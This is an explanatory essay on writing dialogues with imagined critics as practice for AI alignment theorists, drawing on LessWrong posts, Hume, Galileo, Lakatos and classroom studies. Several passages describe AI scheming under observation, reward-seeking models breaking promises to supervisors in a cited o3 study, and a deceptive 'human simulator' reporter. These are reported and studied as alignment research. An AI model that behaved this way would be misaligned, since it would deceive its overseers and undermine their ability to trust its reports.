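# Writing Dialogues with an Imagined Critic as Training for Alignment Theorists

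## What is a dialogue with an imagined critic, and why do alignment theorists write them?

A constructed dialogue is a written conversation in which one author writes every speaker's lines. Usually one character, the favoured speaker, defends a view that the author holds or leans towards, and another, the critic character, objects to it. Often there is also a real opponent, a living person who holds the critic character's view but did not help write the dialogue. Philosophers have written this way since antiquity, and the form is now common among people who work on AI alignment.

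Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in keeping with what people want and value. Alignment theorists worry mainly about systems more capable than any human, which might develop unintended aims during training and then resist correction. Much of their work consists of arguments about whether that would happen and how to prevent it.

Much of this argument takes place on the web forum LessWrong, which has a tag for invented conversations about real subjects. LessWrong's *Dialogue (format)* lists some sixty entries from 2008 to 2026, and more than a quarter of them are by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations. Authors write these dialogues for readers and to practise answering objections. Their value as practice is doubtful, because an author who also writes the critic's lines may come away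 with a better argument or only with the impression of having answered critics who took no part.

### Invented conversations and real ones

LessWrong's list also includes some real conversations, which can look much like imagined ones on the page. Dancy (1995), in *'For Here the Author is Annihilated'*, distinguished a dialogue, which can have as many authors as voices, from writing in dialogue form, which has one author and many voices, none of which need be the author's own.

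Ngo and Yudkowsky's text-chat debate in September 2021 is an example of a dialogue with a real critic. They argued about how hard alignment is, with MIRI's Nate Soares moderating. The transcript's editors fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, moved some messages for clarity and withheld some names, without changing the substance. In a note added afterwards, Yudkowsky explained that the conversation reads unevenly because he had arrived with guesses about where they would get stuck, while Ngo had arrived with questions. This makes Yudkowsky's early replies look evasive. He also asked readers not to report any one of his arguments as his main one, because people who disagree with him get stuck at different points and the conversation changes accordingly.

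An author working alone meets none of this friction, because the critic character asks exactly the question that the next speech answers and gets stuck only where the author thought someone might.

### Explaining and rehearsing

In a dialogue written to explain an idea, the critic asks what a reader would ask at that point. *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2018) uses the form this way to explain why MIRI, an institute worried about AI, was doing such abstract mathematics. The conversation takes place in a world that has aeroplanes but no calculus or theory of gravity. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which shares MIRI's initials. Alfonso, a sceptic, has heard that she fears "spaceplanes", and supposes that the danger comes from malevolent spirits or ill-intentioned builders. Beth is actually worried that nobody knows how to aim a rocket. One launched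 with its nose pointed at the Moon will end up somewhere else, regardless of who launches it.

Alfonso then raises a series of objections, most of them easy to translate back into objections to MIRI. He asks why Beth's institute doesn't work with the engineers who build planes, whether the pilot won't just steer, and why anyone should study cannonballs when nobody will ever travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth answers the last question by explaining that her institute wants to know the angle and speed at which an ideal cannonball, on a perfectly round Earth with no air, would circle forever without landing. Anyone who could get a rocket to the Moon would find that problem easy, she says, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. The simple case also allows exact statements, while the realistic one is too messy to prove anything about. When Alfonso suspects her of wanting mathematical certainty,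 she replies that the chance of success is now roughly zero and that the work is meant to raise it above zero.

In rehearsal, the critic character looks for flaws in the author's view and must be able to win the argument. The clearest case is *Self-dialogue: Do Behaviorist Rewards Make Scheming AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2025), because Byrnes started without knowing which side he was on. The dialogue concerns a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, that learns roughly as a brain does. Its reward signal in training depends only on its visible actions and the state of the world, never on its thoughts. Byrnes asks whether it would scheme, that is, behave well while it is watched and secretly work towards ends of its own. He had strong intuitions both ways, so he gave one set to an Optimist and the other to a Pessimist.

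The Pessimist begins by imagining a machine that gives you a cookie whenever a wispy cloud passes overhead. You come to want cookies but never to care about clouds, and the Pessimist argues that the AGI will likewise want the reward and not the good conduct that earns it. The Optimist answers that whatever regularly comes just before a reward starts to seem good in itself, so helpfulness might too. Many rounds later, the Optimist concedes that the AGI will learn to avoid wrongdoing that others can see, rather than wrongdoing as such, and the Pessimist concedes that the AGI need not think explicitly about getting caught. The Pessimist wins with a different argument from the one at the start. Human raters miss things, so training rewards "follow the norms" only some of the time, while it consistently rewards "follow the norms unless you can get away with it". The Optimist complains at the end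 that the Pessimist has stopped at a convenient moment.

One text can serve both purposes, though not always equally well. Byrnes wrote his dialogue for his own notebook, then cleaned it up, expanded it and published it, admitting that he had no idea whether it would help anyone else. Readers who want only the conclusion have little use for all the steps the author took to reach it, and five months later Byrnes was sending hurried readers to a conventional post a fifth as long.

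### Why the practice appeals to alignment theorists

People in any field can argue with themselves on paper, but alignment theorists have a particular reason to, because a bad argument in their field can go uncorrected for a long time. Many of their claims are about systems nobody has built yet, so they can't expect to find their mistakes by experiment soon. Experiments on existing models help with some questions but not others. Early in Byrnes's dialogue, the Optimist cites an experiment in which a language model behaved as if it cared more about being harmless than about scoring well. The Pessimist doubts that interpretation, and they agree to set language models aside because a brain-like AGI would learn so differently. After that, they have only arguments, analogies and everyday examples to rely on.

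Vagueness makes this worse, as Beth complains in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. People show her institute an enormous flowchart of gears and rudders, she explains why the rocket would miss, and they reply that their rocket won't do that. The plan has so much give in it that nobody can prove it wrong. She wants people to say that in some scenario a given design does one thing, so that somebody else can say no, it does another, and the first person can try to repair it. A constructed dialogue puts that exchange on the page, provided the author lets the critic character keep asking for details. (Alfonso, asked to sketch his rocket's path, says that it goes from the Earth to the Moon.)

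An imagined critic is also easier to consult than a real one. People who could find the flaw in a half-formed alignment argument are probably busy with their own work, and a beginner can't bring them every draft. Writing a dialogue can also help a stuck writer get started. Byrnes had been staring at a blank screen and procrastinating, but the words came quickly once he split the question between two speakers.

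In *Steelman solitaire*, Woods turns the habit into a procedure. The writer puts a claim into an outlining program, nests the strongest objection beneath it and the strongest reply beneath that, and continues until they run out of replies or find one side convincing. Woods adds that people change their minds more easily when they are alone, because they don't lose face. She reports that the method leads her to much better conclusions than unstructured thinking. Byrnes warmly recommends his own version, at least to people who, like him, think by writing. Both enjoy the exercise and are reporting their impressions, and neither compared it with anything under controlled conditions. People who have just argued their way to a satisfying conclusion are also poorly placed to judge whether it is true.

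### Four forms

Alignment dialogues come in roughly four forms, which differ in how much the critic character owes to anyone real.

An allegory moves the dispute to another subject, so readers can set aside their opinions about AI. The drawback is that they may already know who is right. In *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, Alfonso believes that the Sun goes round the Earth, and readers who know otherwise will side with Beth before she gives any reasons. The dialogue is good at conveying what sort of work MIRI thought it was doing, but it gives almost no evidence that aligning an AI is like aiming a rocket, because that claim needs an argument about AI.

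Other authors write about the same subject but invent two characters with opposing views. *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (Davis, 2023) sets Doomimir, who thinks humanity has made no progress on alignment, against Simplicia, who sees some hope in current language models. It ends with the two asking the audience which of them is right. These characters represent camps, so no particular person can complain of being misquoted.

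A third option is for writers to split themselves into two characters, as Byrnes did. In *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics*, a piece on moral philosophy, Karnofsky wrote a conversation between Utilitarian Holden and Non-Utilitarian Holden. He said neither was "a pure straw person" because he had really had such arguments with himself, but he admitted that this instalment served mainly to present the utilitarian's case.

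The riskiest form attributes invented lines to a real, named person or organization, who can read the piece and reply. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) wrote lines for "Imaginary OpenPhil", which stood for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had published a forecast of when AGI would arrive. The speaker's label only sometimes includes the word "Imaginary". The same text contains a paraphrased Luke Muehlhauser, an exchange with the futurist Ray Kurzweil that Yudkowsky presents as real, and a wholly invented nuisance called Humbali, so readers have to watch the labels closely to know which words someone actually said.

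### Plato, Galileo and Hume

Older dialogues had the same problems. Plato's readers can usually tell which side to take because, as Warburton writes in *David Hume Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, he "gave Socrates all the best lines". Scholars disagree about how far any character speaks for Plato, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato*, the usual view is that the main character does in the middle and later works.

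A critic character can be a caricature, and a real opponent may recognise himself in it. A famous example is Galileo's *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632), in which Salviati argues that the Earth moves and Simplicio defends the older view that it stands still. Galileo could say that he had named Simplicio after an ancient commentator on Aristotle, but in Italian the name also suggests a simpleton. Near the end, Galileo gave Simplicio an argument that Pope Urban VIII favoured, that God could bring about what we observe by means beyond human understanding. By most accounts the Pope was offended, and the Inquisition tried Galileo the next year.

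In a letter that Dancy quotes, David Hume told his friend Gilbert Elliot that the best way to write a dialogue would be for two people who really disagreed to write the parts in turn. That would avoid the common error of "putting nothing but nonsense into the mouth of the Adversary". In Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, Cleanthes infers a designer from the order of nature, the sceptic Philo opposes him, and the orthodox Demea is a third party. Hume would have written Philo's part, and he thought Elliot would not have minded writing Cleanthes'. They lived too far apart, so Hume wrote all the parts himself, though he did ask Elliot for help with a weak point in Cleanthes' case.

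Hume divided the good arguments so evenly among the speakers that readers still dispute which one represents him. The main difficulty is the last part, where Philo appears to accept the argument from design after attacking it at length. Davidović (2021) surveys the candidates in *Who Speaks for Hume*. Before 1947 most readers chose Cleanthes. Then the editor Norman Kemp Smith argued that Philo represents Hume throughout. One scholar has proposed Pamphilus, the pupil who narrates, and others say that only the work as a whole speaks for its author. Davidović sides with Philo, and points out that Hume had reason to be careful, since his reputation on religion had twice kept him out of a university post. Dancy thinks that no speaker represents Hume, and that Hume deliberately made the text impossible to interpret conclusively so that readers couldn't settle on any belief about a designer.

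So a dialogue can leave a question open, which a treatise rarely does. But Dancy also notes that when a character argues badly, the reader has to decide whether the author intended the mistake or missed it. Readers of alignment dialogues face the same problem with every weak objection.

### Strawmen, steelmen and two related terms

A strawman is a version of an opposing view that is weaker than the one its holders defend. Yudkowsky anticipated being accused of writing one in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. When Humbali suggests that general intelligence might require simulating a brain neurotransmitter by neurotransmitter, a "Modern person" interrupts to call this an obvious straw argument, and two other characters shout that people would say it. Their reply doesn't settle whether the argument is a strawman, because Yudkowsky wrote their lines too.

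A steelman is the strongest version of an opposing view that the writer can build, whether or not anyone holds it. In Woods's example, one could defend buying organic food by arguing that a single company's monopoly over the food supply would be dangerous. Some buyers may think so, but Woods suspects that a great many just assume natural things are better. Byrnes avoids the word "steelman" for his own dialogue because he was not speaking for anyone else and did not claim to know the best arguments on either side.

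A devil's advocate argues a position because the role requires it, without believing it. Most writers do this when they write the critic's lines. An Ideological Turing Test checks whether someone can state a view they reject so well that judges think they believe it. The monopoly argument for organic food might be a good steelman and still fail this test if the judges had talked a lot with people who buy organic food.

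## How is such a dialogue written so that it tests the author's view?

Before writing the first line, the author has to give the critic a real chance of winning the argument. There is no standard manual, but the steps below cover the points where an author can most easily favor their own view unfairly.

1. State one claim, in words exact enough that somebody could disagree with it.
2. Write down what would count as losing. Do this before any objection is on the page, because afterwards it is tempting to decide that whatever the critic came up with doesn't count.
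3. Collect objections from texts by people who hold the opposing view, and invent new ones only when those run out.
4. Write the critic's turn without planning the reply, which would otherwise shape the objection.
5. Let the critic answer the reply. A critic who hears one answer and then changes the subject is only feeding questions to the favoured speaker.
6. Stop when a turn adds nothing, meaning that it brings no new case, evidence or distinction and doesn't change the claim.
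7. List what the favoured speaker conceded, how the claim shrank and which objections nobody answered.

### A worked example

Suppose the author believes that an assistant trained to follow instructions will keep following them when it is far more capable. The training here is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a human or automated grader scores the results, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. "Far more capable" means able to do work that the grader can't check. "Keep following them" means doing what the user meant, even when nobody would notice a failure.

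The author then writes down two ways they could lose the argument. In the first, the critic describes a different kind of assistant that would score just as well in training but later stop following instructions, and the author finds no good reason why training would produce the obedient kind instead. In the second, the critic presents an experiment in which further training made a model more inclined to side with the grader against its developers.

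The critic opens by saying that training might fail. The favoured speaker replies that any training might fail, and that the claim is about an assistant that has passed every test its developers could think of. The objection is weak because it doesn't describe how the failure would happen, so there is nothing to examine. It does improve the claim slightly, because the author now has to write "passes every test" instead of "trained".

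The third turn is much stronger, and the author takes it from real opponents. The critic describes two assistants, one that tries to do what the instruction asks and one that tries to win the grader's approval. While the grader can tell good work from bad, following the instruction wins approval, so both assistants give the same answers and get the same scores. Once they can do work that the grader can't check, the approval-seeker will produce whatever looks best. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the point more generally. People who predict that powerful AIs will pursue reward and people who predict that they will pursue some almost arbitrary long-term goal can both argue that an AI with the motive they predict would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the same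 training behaviour can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it.

The favoured speaker now needs a reason to expect the obedient kind, and finds one in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. By the end, the model has learned a great deal about instructions and what people mean by them, but little about the particular process that will grade it. Reward strengthens whatever produced the good behaviour, so if the first rewards strengthen a habit of following instructions, a habit of pleasing the grader may never develop. A commenter on Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) makes this argument about an AI rewarded for approaching a diamond, but allows that the argument may be wrong.

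In the fifth turn, the critic replies that the text models learn from also contains plenty about AIs that misbehave. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* discusses the worry that such text could teach models to expect AIs to misbehave. The critic adds that the argument applies mainly to the start of training. Guessing what the grader checks is useful on almost any task, so a long run of reinforcement learning gives the model many chances to pick up the habit. The critic then asks what anyone would observe if the favoured speaker were right. Good behaviour in training isn't enough evidence, because the approval-seeker behaves well too.

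In the sixth turn, the favoured speaker proposes testing whether a model does what its grader rewards or what its developers want when it is led to believe that the two differ. An assistant that follows instructions should do what the developers want, however long the reinforcement learning goes on.

In the next turn, the critic reports that researchers have run this test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved partway through training, before any safety training. A capable model might recognise a test if the prompt told it what the grader rewards, so they trained the copies further on invented documents written to look like ordinary articles and papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another learned the reverse. Each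 copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for a coding task.

An earlier checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a checkpoint from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

In the eighth turn, the favoured speaker objects that these checkpoints had no safety training, and that some of the other tests gave OpenAI's leadership very odd preferences, such as strong views on for-loops. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Measuring reward-seeking via contrastive belief updates* makes much the same objections and expects safety training to make models favour the developers over the grader. But the commenter also notes that gpt-oss-120b, an open model that did have safety training,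 favoured the grader too.

In the ninth turn, the critic defends the odd preferences by citing a check on the method from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work. The researchers trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, then measured each model's loyalties with similar coding preferences. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. The critic concedes that nobody has tested a system far more capable than people. After that, the favoured speaker can only repeat the point about safety training, so the author ends the dialogue.

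The experiment is of the kind the author said beforehand would defeat the original claim, so that claim fails. The narrower claim that survives is that an assistant will keep following instructions when it is far more capable if training has taught it to follow them for their own sake. Good behaviour under a grader isn't enough to show that training has done this, and the favoured speaker conceded that passing tests can't settle the matter. The claim now covers only assistants for which there is separate evidence of what they are aiming for, rather than all well-behaved assistants. The author can now look into two questions that the dialogue raised but didn't answer: whether safety training closes the gap, and whether the pretraining argument works for models that get less reinforcement learning.

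Real opponents might not accept this critic as their representative even if its objections come from published work, so this needs a separate test.

### Builder and breaker

In that dialogue, the author was free to let the favoured speaker call the approval-seeking assistant far-fetched without arguing further. The builder and breaker procedure has rules against this. The builder proposes a method, the breaker looks for a case where it fails, and the rules define what each may do and what counts as a failure.

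Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the rules for such a dialogue in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation that works on alignment theory. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It considers many plans, predicts what the security camera would show after each one, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would leave a fake diamond in front of the camera. An AI that predicts the video by working out that the diamond will be swapped must in some sense know about the swap, and ARC wanted a way to train it to tell people. The report calls the part of the model that answers questions the "reporter".

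A round begins when the builder proposes a training method. The report's first proposal is to train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure what happened, in the hope that it will keep answering honestly in harder ones.

The breaker then describes a test case, including how the AI and its human trainers reason. Here both use networks of linked variables, but the variables are different. The people have a variable for where the diamond is, while the AI has one for what is at each point in space. The builder says a good reporter would check each point, find the diamond and translate its position into human terms. The breaker responds with a bad reporter called the human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

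The honest reporter and the human simulator both answer every training question correctly, so nothing in the training data favours the honest one. If the people who label the examples make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies those mistakes. Later the AI finds a way to fool the camera without any person noticing, and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. The builder may argue that the case is implausible, or ask for more details in the hope of finding a contradiction. If that works, the breaker has to look for another case, and if it doesn't, the builder needs another method.

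To win, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the model knows it is wrong. A swapped diamond qualifies because the AI predicted the video by predicting the swap, but a borderline case that people would argue about doesn't. ARC rejects a method as soon as anyone finds one possible situation in which it fails, however unlikely, because a method that works on human-level AI might break soon afterwards with little warning.

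After losing this round, the builder suggests that a person should operate the vault and try to fool other people, then label the examples with what really happened. The human simulator now gets some answers wrong, because it reports what the fooled observers believe. But the breaker only has to improve it slightly. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. A reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred will match the operator's labels, but it will still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

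The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later offered the public prizes for new proposals. One group of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers varied more. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a bad reporter that uses the AI's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the situations that fit the video, so its answers vary without being any more honest.

In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano acts as both proposer and critic, as the writer of a dialogue does. He alternates between thinking of an alignment method and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails, and he treats a story as plausible until something rules it out. He later rejected one such story, which was about imitative generalization, a proposal to search for a model of the world that people can understand. In the story, the AI predicts everything by simulating the world at the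 level of atoms, which leaves people no way to connect the atoms to anything they care about. Christiano then noticed that the story was inconsistent, because no computer can run such a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself.

The relief was temporary, because an AI that reasons with concepts merely stranger or lower-level than ours creates the same difficulty. Christiano went back to looking for a better method. He might have missed both the error and the repair if he had stated his first objection only as "people may not understand the AI's model of the world".

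Demski sees the game as cooperative, with the two roles guarding against different mistakes. He thinks most of Alfonso's errors in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* come from not understanding the game. His breaker attacks implausible assumptions and looks for situations in which every assumption holds but things still go badly. The commenter who supplied the pretraining argument above is less keen, arguing that each round makes the players assume another speculative danger, until they are working on a tiny, contorted set of solutions and have given up on simple ones that might have worked. Demski replies that the builder can answer a counterexample with that sort of argument, and that any bias may come from how people play.

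Both have a point, and which matters more depends on the claim. ARC was looking for a method that works in every case, so one odd case was enough to reject a method. The claim in the instruction-following dialogue was a prediction, and an odd case doesn't refute a prediction unless it is fairly likely. For claims like that, Demski suggests a version in which the builder argues only that something is probable, and has to state an assumption for each counterexample dismissed as unlikely. The pretraining argument would then be a stated assumption, which the critic could keep attacking.

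### Prover and Skeptic

*A precis of the dialogical account of deduction* (Dutilh Novaes, 2015) describes mathematical proof as an exchange of this kind. Prover wants to establish a conclusion and begins by asking Skeptic to grant some premises. Prover then makes a series of statements, each supposed to follow from what Skeptic has granted. Skeptic can grant premises, offer a counterexample to a step that doesn't follow, or ask for clarification when Prover moves too fast. If every step follows necessarily, Prover wins whatever Skeptic does.

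Critic characters neglect to ask for clarification more often than they neglect any other move. Dutilh Novaes imagines a Prover who gets Skeptic to grant the basic axioms of number theory and immediately concludes Fermat's Last Theorem. No counterexample exists, because the theorem is true, but nobody would learn anything from such a proof. Skeptic therefore has to help as well as oppose, by making Prover break the argument into steps small enough to be convincing.

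Holden Karnofsky played this part for ARC. In *Consider trying the ELK contest* (2022), he recalls asking why some very simple fixes wouldn't work. ARC had assumed readers would see why, and changed its report to explain it.

A written proof usually has only one voice, but Dutilh Novaes argues that Skeptic is still present because the rules of proof now serve Skeptic's function. A reader objected that this may only mean that a mathematician plays both the convincer and the convinced, like Aristotle's physician who treats himself. She replied that proofs keep enough of a dialogue's structure for the comparison to be more than a useful way of thinking.

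The reader's description is accurate for the author of a constructed dialogue, and the rules offer less protection because few steps in an alignment argument follow necessarily, whereas anyone with the training can check whether a step in a proof follows. The move from "it obeys in training" to "it will obey later", for example, doesn't follow necessarily. The critic can still ask for the missing steps, which is how the instruction-following dialogue came to discuss pretraining.

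Real Skeptics are useful even in mathematics. *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*, the book in which Dutilh Novaes develops her account, includes a case study of a failed proof that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is inconsistent. The mathematician Edward Nelson, who had worked on the idea for years, announced the proof in 2011. Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk pointed to a step that didn't work. Nelson defended the step at first, but within a few days he agreed that they were right and withdrew the proof.

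### Lakatos and objections from history

Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) is a constructed dialogue whose objections come largely from the historical record. A teacher and pupils named after Greek letters discuss the claim that, for a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals two. A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In a proof that goes back to the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy, the teacher removes one face, stretches the rest flat, divides it into triangles, and takes the triangles away one at a time until only one is left, keeping track of the count.

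A pupil then produces a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole inside it. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces is 4. Lakatos's footnotes trace the example to Simon Lhuilier, who thought of it in the early nineteenth century after seeing crystals enclosed in other crystals in a friend's collection.

The replies also have historical models. A pupil called Delta declares that the hollow cube isn't a real polyhedron, and changes the definition again when the next counterexample turns up. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. A better reply is to look for the step in the proof that fails. If you remove a face from the hollow cube, you can't stretch what remains flat, because it is in two separate pieces. The class can then make that step a condition of the theorem, which limits it to solids that can be stretched flat once a face is removed. The claim in the instruction-following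 dialogue changed similarly when an unstated assumption about the assistant's goal became an explicit condition.

Dutilh Novaes (2020), in *The Prover–Skeptic Dialogues*, treats Lakatos's account as a prominent attempt to explain deduction through dialogue. Its advantage as a model for alignment writers is that Lakatos wasn't limited to objections he could have thought of himself, though he did choose their order and who would answer them. He called the result a distilled history and put the real history in the footnotes, where readers can check what he changed.

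Delta's evasions also show why a counterexample that meets a stated rule is hard to dismiss. The class had agreed on the formula, and for the hollow cube it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, so Delta has to change the definition openly. An objection in ordinary prose is easier to evade. The favoured speaker can call it interesting, doubt that it matters or answer a slightly different point, and it is hard to say exactly when the reply has failed. If the author has already written down what counts as a counterexample, the favoured speaker has to show that the case doesn't meet the rule, change the claim or give it up.

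The writer still has to think of the cases, and someone who writes both parts also decides whether each case meets the rule. It is easier to judge a case generously under an alignment rule than under a rule of arithmetic. Christiano admits that "plausible failure story" is vague, though he can make most of his own stories quite specific.

### Use in mentoring

Some alignment mentors have used builder and breaker with their students, mostly with real people in the two roles. The best record is *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, a participant's account of six weeks of online workshops in late 2022. SERI MATS matches newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors. On the second day, Wentworth had participants work in a shared document in groups of two or three. One person listed as many alignment proposals as possible, the others wrote underneath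 how they might break them, and the proposer could add repairs below that.

They repeated the exercise in the fifth week, but this time Wentworth first had them read published criticisms and look for whatever most directly challenged their favorite strategies. He also asked which failures recurred across proposals, since he regards those as the core problems. The participant found that playing quickly required knowing the proposals and their weaknesses by heart, and suggested that people who don't could look them up as they play.

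An *Alignment Game Tree* document, apparently from these workshops, shows how a round goes. Someone proposes an AI that works for only five minutes with limited resources. The breaker says that this AI could hand the job to another five-minute AI, and so on forever. The builder suggests banning successors, which would need a rigorous definition of a successor, or giving the AI a real preference for finishing within five minutes. The breaker asks whether defining that preference might be as hard as aligning the AI, and the branch ends there with an empty bullet point.

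*An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023) adapts the game for one person who alternates between the two roles, which makes it closer to a constructed dialogue. In its example, the builder proposes an "oracle", an AI that only makes predictions and so has no reason to act against us. The breaker asks what happens if, six months later, a rival laboratory builds an AI that does act. The builder responds that the oracle could warn of such projects and help work out how to persuade the rival to stop. The author has also run the exercise as a workshop, and advises people who get stuck to show their notes to somebody more optimistic about the idea. There seems to be no published account of an alignment mentor asking students to write a full dialogue with an imagined critic.

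## Does writing both sides improve reasoning?

Psychologists have tested dialogue-writing on students, though on a much easier subject than alignment. In *Solitary Discourse Is a Productive Activity*, Zavala and Kuhn (2017) gave sixty undergraduates a sheet about an invented election for mayor of a troubled city. It listed the city's problems (housing costs, teenage crime, traffic, school dropouts and unemployment) and the promises of the two candidates. Thirty students, chosen at random, wrote an argument between two television commentators who supported different candidates and were described as evenly matched experts. The other thirty wrote an essay considering the merits of each candidate. Everyone then wrote a script for a two-minute television appearance supporting the candidate they preferred.

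The dialogues averaged 9.33 separate ideas and the essays 6.67. Of the 30 dialogue writers, 25 made at least one integrative comparison, meaning one that weighs several of the candidates' plans against each other. Only 9 of the 30 essay writers did. One student, for example, argued that Diaz's new housing and stadium would together create jobs and bring rents down, whereas simply reducing rents, as Cruz promised, would change nothing.

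Some of that difference comes from the dialogue form, since it is hard to write Doug's reply to Chuck without comparing their candidates. The researchers also asked the dialogue writers for the best-argued debate they could construct, but gave the essay writers no similar instruction. The television script is a fairer test because both groups had the same task. In it, 60% of the essay writers made at least one unsupported claim, compared with 20% of the dialogue writers. One essay writer praised Cruz as reliable, trustworthy and organised without mentioning anything she had promised to do. A dialogue writer who also chose Cruz complained that Diaz had no plan for teenage crime.

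Finally, the students took an oral test of how they understood knowledge. They read two historians' conflicting accounts of a war between fictional countries, then explained why the accounts differed and whether anyone could be certain what had happened. Absolutists think such questions have one certain, factual answer. Others treat the accounts as opinions that nobody can rank, or as judgements that evidence can support to different degrees. The researchers classed eight of the essay writers and none of the dialogue writers as absolutists.

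### Two analyses of the same scripts

The result for the television scripts is less certain than it looks. *How Construction of a Dialog Influences Argumentive Writing and Epistemological Understanding*, Zavala's doctoral dissertation from a year earlier (2016), concluded that the benefit "largely disappeared" in the scripts. The data are clearly the same. The experiment's design and group sizes match, as do the students' ages, college years and ethnic backgrounds, the 9.33 and 6.67 ideas, the 25 and 9 students who made integrative comparisons, and the eight absolutists. The difference is in how she coded the scripts, that is, sorted their statements into types for counting.

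In the dissertation, Zavala coded the scripts in the same way as the dialogues and essays. Thirteen dialogue writers and sixteen essay writers made at least one claim of the weakest type, which doesn't link a candidate's plan to any of the city's problems. Chance could easily produce that difference. Ten students in each group made an integrative comparison. Sixteen dialogue writers and eleven essay writers addressed the rival candidate's plans at all, a difference that could also be due to chance.

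For the paper, Zavala and Kuhn counted the mentions of problems and promises in each script, the links between the two, the criticisms of a candidate's position and the comparisons between candidates. They compared those counts with the number of statements that had no support of any kind. On this coding, six dialogue writers and eighteen essay writers had made an unsupported statement, compared with thirteen and sixteen in the earlier analysis. A broader notion of support might explain the fall among dialogue writers, since a student who says that Cruz will raise teachers' pay, without saying which problem that would solve, has at least mentioned a promise. But a broader notion should also have lowered the number of essay writers, which rose. Zavala and Kuhn don't mention the earlier analysis in the paper, and they report how often two coders agreed about the dialogues and essays but not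 about the scripts.

The paper's most striking figures depend on this change. Zavala and Kuhn report that, relative to unsupported statements, the odds of mentioning a city problem in the script were 27.55 times higher for the dialogue group, and the odds of criticising a candidate's position were almost 40 times higher. The dialogue writers averaged 2.07 mentions of a problem and 0.20 unsupported statements per script, or about ten mentions for each unsupported statement. The essay writers averaged 1.23 and 1.07, or slightly more than one. The dialogue writers' ratio is about nine times the essay writers', and the published figure of 27.55 is higher because it comes from a model that also allows for differences between individual writers. But the dialogue writers mentioned only 1.7 times as many problems. Most of the difference between the ratios comes from how few unsupported statements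 they made, and the two codings differ on that count.

The dialogue writers probably produced more detailed scripts. It is much less clear whether they then compared and criticised more when arguing for their own choice, and a second analysis of sixty scripts gives a second chance to find a difference by luck. Zavala describes an unpublished pilot study with younger pupils that looks more encouraging. In a later writing task, 63% of the 62 pupils who had written a dialogue tried to weaken the opposing side, compared with 48% of the 27 who had written an essay. All of them had already taken a several-year course in argument, so the dialogue may have reinforced skills they already had.

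The finding about absolutists has a different weakness, which is that nobody tested the students beforehand. Random assignment should make groups alike on average, but with only thirty students in each, they can easily differ by chance. The dialogue group had more final-year students (sixteen to nine), more students with debating experience (eight to three), and slightly higher grades. None of these differences was statistically significant, but absolutists had much lower grades than everyone else, so some of the eight absolutists may have ended up in the essay group by chance. Zavala and Kuhn suggest only that writing a dialogue made students more aware, perhaps briefly, that conflicting claims can each have reasonable support.

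Neither analysis measured whether students reached a correct conclusion, and there was no correct conclusion to reach because the election was invented. Most of the students had never debated or studied argument, and they had little stake in strangers' opinions of fictional politicians. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment.

### Practice with other people

Writing a dialogue may reveal skill that people have acquired elsewhere. At a school in China, 54 pupils aged 11 and 12 took a four-month course in argument, taught through dialogue. As a test, each then wrote an argument between two evenly matched classmates about whether the country should ban the sale of tobacco. They did better than 50 pupils of the same age who hadn't taken the course. They also did as well as 52 pupils two years older at answering the other side, and better at using evidence to support claims.

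Pupils who write one-sided essays may therefore be able to answer the other side without realising that an essay calls for it. That would also fit the dissertation's results, because the students compared the candidates when the form required it and mostly stopped when it didn't. An alignment theorist might likewise write a good critic in a dialogue and still write a one-sided paper afterwards. Zavala points out that pupils whose discussion skills did carry over to their essays had spent between five weeks and three years arguing with real classmates. Her own students wrote a single dialogue in a session of about an hour.

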